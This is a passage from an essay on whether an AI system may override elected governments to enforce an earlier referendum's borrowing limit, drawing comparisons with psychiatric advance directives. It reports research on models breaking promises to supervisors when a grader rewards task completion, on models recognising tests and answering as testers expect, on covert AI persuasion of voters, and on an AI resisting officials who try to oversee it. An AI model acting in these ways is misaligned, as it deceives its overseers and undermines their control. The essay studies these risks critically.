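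The answer no longer works if the system also has to stop the officials. To enforce the limit without their cooperation, the designers would have to build a system that keeps control of the auctions when the elected government tries to take it back. The AI would then be resisting the people trying to oversee it in year ten, however sincerely the voters of year one had authorised this.

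## Whether the medical justification carries over to politics

Hospital staff also resist the person who authorised them. P gave them their instructions while he was well, and they refuse when he orders them to unlock the ward during an episode. A defender of the budget authority can ask why a system that blocks a finance minister because of an earlier referendum should be any worse. The answer depends on at least six features that make P's directive defensible, and the borrowing limit has few of them.

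| Question | P's directive | The borrowing limit in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed to it? | P, the only person it binds | About 49% of the electorate |
| How does anyone know the refusal is defective? | Clinicians assess P's capacity | Nobody assesses the voters, only the budget |
| Who judges the result afterwards? | P, once he is well | An electorate with different members |
| Who carries it out? | Clinicians who answer to courts and regulators | An AI system and the debt office |
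| How long does it last? | Days or weeks at a time | Another five years |
| Who suffers if the refusal prevails? | Mainly P | Mostly later taxpayers |

### People who never agreed

By year ten, just over half of the electorate had either opposed the limit or joined after the referendum, whereas P's directive binds nobody who opposed it or arrived after it was made.

Every old law binds people who never agreed to it, but a simple majority in parliament could repeal most of those laws, which is a large part of why it is fair to apply them. The borrowing limit lacks that justification because a simple majority could not repeal it.

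A better reply is that borrowing also binds people who never agreed to it. If the housing coalition sells 30-year bonds, about 45% of the electorate when the bonds fall due will be people who had no vote in year ten, and they will have to repay or refinance the debt. Whichever side wins, some people will bear the consequences of a decision they had no part in.

This is a good argument for some restraint on borrowing, but unlike a Ulysses contract, it doesn't depend on advance authorisation. It justifies the limit as protection for later taxpayers, and would justify it equally well if nobody had voted for it in advance. Psychiatry already separates protecting others from advance authorisation, since doctors can detain a patient who endangers other people whether or not he ever signed a directive. On the other side, later taxpayers would inherit the houses as well as the debt.

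### No capacity test for a majority

Clinicians assess P by a standard that applies to everyone. They may apply it badly, but P's daughter cannot change the standard to win an argument with him. The standard concerns how he reaches his decision, not whether the decision is wise.

The budget authority, by contrast, examines only the budget and can override it on its content alone. Nobody asks whether the voters or their representatives were thinking clearly. This resembles the Dutch woman's list of eight warning signs, except that she wrote her list about herself.

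The drafters could try to add a test of the majority's judgement. They could require parliament to debate any large deficit for three months. That would be easy to check, but a determined majority could pass the test by waiting, so the requirement would only impose a delay. Or they could require a survey showing that most voters understood the coalition's plan, but somebody would have to choose the questions. Supporters of the limit would want to ask about interest payments and the coalition would want to ask about rents, and both would have good reasons.

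The best reply is that the drafters could set the questions in year one, before anyone knew which budget they would affect. This works for tests of mental capacity, because people who disagree about nearly everything else can agree that a man who thinks his savings are infinite should not manage them. But the voters of year one were already divided 60 to 40 over borrowing. Any test of whether people understand borrowing properly would have reflected that division, so Waldron's point about good-faith disagreement would apply to the test as much as to the budget.

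### A manufactured majority

A manufactured majority is harder to defend. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system with hidden funders drafts a citizens' initiative for mass deportations and organises the signature drive. It then fills online forums with invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers who debate in perfect local dialect. The measure passes with 58% of the vote. The voters are all real people who choose freely in the ordinary sense, but most of the public debate is fake.

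Suppose something similar produced the housing coalition's victory. Its voters would still have their faculties, but they would have decided under an influence designed to bypass their judgement. An electorate is unlikely to come much closer than this to Ulysses' position when he heard the Sirens.

It is uncertain how often this could happen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use a chatbot built for the study. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants received a version with secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved support for a hypothetical ballot proposal by about one percentage point in the intended direction, an effect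 too small to distinguish from zero. Four in ten of these participants never encountered the subject. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 percentage points.

People rarely have such a conversation unless a researcher pays them to. Even if every such conversation moved votes as much as those in the experiment did, a campaign would have to hold one with nearly two in five voters to account for the eight points by which David Altman's imagined measure exceeds 50%. A one-point effect, if real, could decide only a very close vote.

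The experiment by Velez and colleagues is only partly reassuring, because it changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. Their participants knew they were in a study. The experiment also did not test a crowd of invented neighbours who all seem to agree, the main source of influence in David Altman's story. In other experiments, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on what people did as well as what they thought. A manufactured majority is therefore possible, though probably harder to produce than many people fear.

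### A rerun instead of an override

European courts have already dealt with elections they thought had been distorted. Romania held the first round of a presidential election on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December, but annulled it four days later, after the government declassified intelligence reports. In *The integrity of the democratic process and judicial control*, Grabenwarter (2026) recounts the court's finding that one candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion that exploited social media algorithms and evaded electoral law. The court ordered a rerun of the whole election, but did not choose a president or decide what the next one should do.

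The normal remedy for an annulled election is a new one, and the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, insists that one must follow any annulment. Its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) describes two earlier cases that show why. Ukraine's Supreme Court annulled the presidential runoff of 2004 because of fraud, and the declared loser won the repeat. Austria's Constitutional Court annulled the runoff of 2016, partly because officials had released early results before the polls closed. Alexander Van der Bellen, who had narrowly won the first time, won again. The Austrian judges could not have known whether the irregularities had changed the outcome, but they did not need to know because the voters could choose again.

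A rerun does for an electorate roughly what turning down the stimulation did for the Dutch Parkinson's patient. It tries to remove the influence and then puts the question to the same people. A court that instead imposed the decision it thought voters would have made would be guessing from poor evidence. Judges can count stolen ballots, but the Venice Commission acknowledges that they find it much harder to establish how a dishonest campaign affected voters' opinions. The European Court of Human Rights relied on this difficulty when it gave Britain wide discretion over how to respond to Russian interference. The commission asks for genuine and objective doubt, and for evidence that goes beyond secret intelligence. It does not ask for proof that an irregularity changed the result, because it thinks that would be too high a hurdle.

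A rerun may be no better than the first vote if the fake neighbours are still online. Romania's electoral authority excluded the candidate who had benefited, Călin Georgescu, from the repeat election. Most of Europe's electoral systems did not penalise candidates in this way when the commission surveyed them in 2009. Excluding someone whom many people want to vote for makes a rerun more like an override.

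A second vote may also come too late to prevent harm. If a manipulated parliament let a laboratory make a lethal pathogen more contagious, an outbreak could occur before a new election. This risk justifies keeping the laboratory shut until the new vote, but not for another five years if voters elect the same majority without the manipulation. The debt office could likewise hold back the extra €20 billion until the country votes again.

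A manufactured majority might also have created the budget authority. The 60% who approved the limit in year one could have spent the campaign reading accounts of ruined savings from pensioners who didn't exist. Whoever investigates the coalition's victory would have to be willing to investigate that referendum by the same standard. The authority could hardly be the investigator, because it would be deciding whether to count the votes of people who want to abolish it.

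David Altman's own remedies leave the decision with voters. They include labels on synthetic content, penalties for fake grassroots campaigns, independent audits, and a compulsory period of debate before a citizens' initiative reaches the ballot. Audits look promising because, as Velez and colleagues point out, even covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers. Auditors can ask the chatbot the same questions every week and check whether its answers change.

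### What would count as recovery

Once the patient recovers, he can tell his doctors whether they were right to override him. Many patients who were treated under compulsion without having asked for it in advance say their doctors were wrong, so his answer is a real check on them.

The equivalent for a country is hard to identify. It might be voters renewing the limit when it expires, which would show that the electorate of year 15 approves of it. But that electorate is not the one the authority overruled in year 10, and many of its members will have grown up with the limit.

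Researchers could avoid this problem by following the same people. They might interview 2,000 of the coalition's voters after the election and again three years later, and ask whether they are glad the authority stopped the extra borrowing. If nearly all of them were, that would count against the claim that the authority had thwarted their wishes. However, these voters would never have seen the houses. P can compare because he has been through episodes without early treatment, but if the authority stops the borrowing every time, voters never find out what it would have done.

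The best candidate for a political equivalent of the patient's recovery is a second decision by the same people once the excitement of the campaign has faded. Sometimes this happens quickly, as when British ministers dropped most of their tax cuts within a month in 2022. But a coalition's representatives might vote to borrow beyond a set limit, then vote the same way six months later. If a supporter of the limit says that they still have not recovered, "recovery" just means agreeing with the limit, and no vote could count against it.

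### Who checks the AI's finding

If P's psychiatrist is wrong about his capacity, a second clinician may disagree, and a court can examine the psychiatrist under oath. In the borrowing example, the AI's finding takes effect without anyone's approval. The drafters would presumably test the system first, so protection against a wrong finding depends largely on what those tests can show.

Developers train advanced models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model that were saved at different stages of this process and had no safety training. They trained two copies of the same version on different sets of thousands of invented documents. One set described a grader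 that rewarded finishing a task by any means and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, while the other reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could finish the work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of the model | Broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
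|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

As training went on, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it had learned about the grader. The pattern was similar in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report to regulators. These were unfinished models with implanted beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues limit their main measurements to coding tasks. We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often a finished budget system would go wrong.

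More generally, a model that does what its designers intend and a model that does what its grader rewards will behave identically whenever the two agree. Suppose a panel of economists scores the budget system's rulings on 1,000 practice budgets, and the panel's view matches the law in 980 of them. A system that had learned only to match the panel's view would apply the law correctly 98% of the time, and would get full marks on a final test graded by the same panel. The other 20 would tend to be cases like the railway guarantee, where the clause is unclear and economists have strong opinions, and these are also the most likely to cause a dispute with parliament.

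Defenders of the authority can fairly reply that judges have patrons and prejudices too, and that nobody can uncover them by making a judge decide 10,000 invented cases. The experiment with o3 shows what testers can discover about a model, but they needed to retrain copies of it, which outsiders can do only if the owner lets them. Højmark and colleagues also found that models sometimes recognised a test of this kind and gave the answer they expected the testers to want, so asking the system whether it follows the law or the panel would not settle much.

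### Contesting the finding

Testing happens before the system is in use, so the coalition also needs a way to challenge the result once the system has blocked a budget. EU law gives individuals some rights against automated decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law permits such a decision, the person affected can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role of certain high-risk systems in a decision.

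A parliament probably could not use either right, since both protect people from decisions about themselves. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) notes that the right to contest applies only to solely automated decisions, and argues that explaining how a model works is not enough to let someone contest its decision. The coalition would need evidence that the forecast was wrong, which an account of the figures that mattered most might not provide.

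The drafters would therefore have to write their own procedure. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) says people need a "credible second look". Reviewers should be impartial, have guaranteed access to the record, work to deadlines and be able to provide a remedy. In the borrowing example, a court might have 30 days to hear the coalition's economists, inspect the forecast and release the money if the authority had made a mistake.

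Review by judges would help a good deal, but it would also change the institution, because judges who assessed the evidence afresh would be making the decision, with the AI advising them. The review would not be credible if they nearly always deferred to the AI. A human decision can also be harder to contest than an automated one. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that when a person decides with a model's help, whoever challenges the decision also needs to understand how that person used the model's recommendation. The judges would therefore have to publish their own reasons, not just the forecast.

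Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a human has to be answerable at some point, because a language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any output and so gives people no stable position to hold it to. Judges also rationalise, but they are expected to be consistent with their record and can suffer if they contradict it. Revel and Pénigaud connect this with the idea of a right to a human decision. For P, that right is easy to respect, because a named psychiatrist signs the form. If the budget system made a bad finding, responsibility would be spread among the voters of year one, the drafters, the company that trained the system and the panel that scored it.

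### Five more years, and other people's houses

Comparing P's few weeks on a ward with the limit's remaining five years is slightly unfair, because his directive may also be in force for ten years, and only each use of it is short. The authority's findings likewise apply to one budget at a time. But P can cancel his directive in any of the long periods when he is well. The coalition's supporters have no such periods, since nobody certifies that a majority is well enough to revoke the limit, and they need 60% of the vote to do so at any time in the 15 years.

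The remaining difference is who is harmed. If staff give in to P and he leaves, he will probably lose his furniture and some of his children's trust. His children suffer too, but he bears most of the harm. If the authority gives in to the coalition, people paying taxes decades later will bear much of the cost.

A supporter of the limit might say that this makes the political case stronger than the medical one. Mill thought that harm to others was a far better reason for interfering with someone than the person's own good. The argument is sound up to a point, especially for the pathogen. The harm could be enormous and irreversible, and it would also fall on people in other countries who had no vote. But a real danger of this kind is a reason to ban the research whether or not an earlier electorate authorised the ban, and earlier authorisation would not provide that reason if the danger were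 not real.

Both decisions about the housing budget harm other people. Borrowing leaves debts to later taxpayers, while keeping to the limit leaves families in overcrowded flats. Choosing between them means deciding whose losses matter more, which is an ordinary political question. Nobody has to make this kind of choice for P, because the flat and the freedom he could lose are both his own.

### Consent and expert judgement

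Some people will think that this comparison misses the main attraction of advance consent, which is that it can give an expert the right to command. Even if the AI forecasts deficits better than anyone in parliament, that alone doesn't give it this right. The philosopher David Estlund challenged rule by experts by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A brilliant surgeon may not operate on a stranger merely because the operation would succeed, but may do so once the stranger agrees. On this view, the referendum likewise gave the budget authority the right to command.

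Consent adds something to competence by giving the expert permission to act on the person who consented. The surgeon needs permission only from the patient, whereas in the borrowing example the limit also applies to people who never agreed to it. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish authority, which gives people reasons to obey, from coercion, which restricts what they can do. Those who voted for the limit may have given themselves a reason to accept the authority's findings, but the authority simply stops everyone else.

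Steingrüber and Baum, writing about the values built into AI systems, add that a restriction is not coercive if people can easily go elsewhere. Someone whose AI assistant refuses to buy meat can use another assistant or walk to the butcher, but the coalition has no other debt office to turn to.

Treating the majority's vote as everyone's consent because that is how referendums work leads to what Steingrüber and Baum call the bootstrapping problem, which is that a procedure supposed to justify something needs a justification itself. If the reason for accepting the result in year one is that citizens voted as equals, the election in year ten has the same justification and is more recent. Supporters of the limit need a reason why the first vote should outrank the second, other than the fact that it was a vote.

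Consent can also end. P's directive remains valid after he refuses only if his illness makes the refusal defective. A voter who supported the limit in year one and changed her mind in year eight, after seeing what it did to rents, has no comparable impairment, so her consent has ended. The authority could ask for fresh consent every year, and the command would be legitimate for as long as a majority gave it, but a majority that currently supports the limit does not need to be overridden.

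Revel and Pénigaud hold that political authority depends on informed and conditional authorisation, so people have to understand what they are agreeing to and be able to withdraw their consent. They worry that if citizens regard an advisory system as superintelligent, hardly anyone will feel qualified to disagree with it, and people will defer to it blindly. Patients sometimes defer to doctors in this way, which is one reason the laws on directives involve outsiders.

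The idea that consent turns expertise into authority works best for narrow, technical questions. Parliament can agree to treat the AI's deficit figure as official, much as two people selling a house can agree to accept a surveyor's valuation without letting the surveyor decide whether to sell.

### The medical safeguards in the borrowing example

The laws on self-binding directives rely heavily on safeguards, and drafters of political limits could adapt most of them. In place of Vermont's independent explainer, an electoral commission could send every household a worked example before the referendum: "If you vote yes, 55% of voters may one day try to end this limit and fail." But Vermont's explainer also certifies that the person making the directive appeared to understand it, and nobody can certify that for millions of voters. The commission could instead survey a sample and postpone the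 vote if few grasped how hard the limit would be to remove.

A second assessor would reduce mistakes. The table adds a second, equally accurate forecast to the earlier example, in which an authority acts on any forecast above 3%. In the last column, the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, so they tend to err in the same direction.

| What the government would really borrow | One forecast | Two must agree, independent errors | Two must agree, partly shared errors |
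|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (within the limit) | 31% | 10% | 16% |
| 3.5% | 69% | 48% | 55% |
| 5% | 98% | 96% | 96% |

If the two systems' errors were independent, a careful government would face one or two mistaken interventions over 15 years instead of four or five. However, about half of the budgets that exceed the limit by half a point would get through. The coalition's 5% budget would almost certainly still trigger the rule. The systems will share some errors if they learned from the same data or from similar panels of economists, so the second should come from a different developer and be scored differently.

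The limit already covers only central government borrowing. To keep its scope narrow, the drafters could let parliament's reading prevail where the clause is unclear, as with the railway guarantee. This would correspond to the medical presumption of capacity. Governments would respond by moving some borrowing into state-owned companies, so a fair rule would be easier to evade.

The grant could also expire after four years instead of 15. On the same turnover assumptions, its original supporters would still make up 55% of the electorate. A simple majority could renew it, but it would lapse if nobody held a vote. This is better than leaving it in force until someone objects, because silence is as weak a sign of approval here as it is with P's directive.

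Advice easily meets all these conditions. A published forecast does not prevent anyone from acting, and a wrong one damages the authority's credibility but does parliament very little harm. The main risk is that representatives defer to the advice too readily, which they can correct at the next vote.

Delay can also be justified, if the drafters keep it short and let a court end it early. A six-month pause is the nearest political equivalent to P's fortnight on a ward. It gives the same representatives a chance to reconsider and allows time to investigate suspected manipulation, and a simple majority decides at the end. However, people who never agreed to the limit still have to wait, and if the system is wrong, it needlessly delays some of a careful government's borrowing. An authority that could delay every budget might also wear down a majority it could not formally defeat, so the drafters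 should allow only one pause for each budget.

The medical justification does not support a binding override. Better explanation and a second assessor would make the authority's findings more accurate, but the housing coalition admits that it wants to borrow 5%, so the dispute is over whether it may. None of the safeguards gives later voters a say in the original decision or provides a test of whether their judgement is impaired. Shortening the grant and letting a simple majority revoke it would solve much of the problem, but would also reduce the override to a delay.

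A supporter of the override would have to defend it on other grounds, such as preventing harm to later generations or Kis's claim that some decisions belong with whichever body makes them best. But no AI-guided institution with this kind of power has the record of good decisions that Kis's claim requires.
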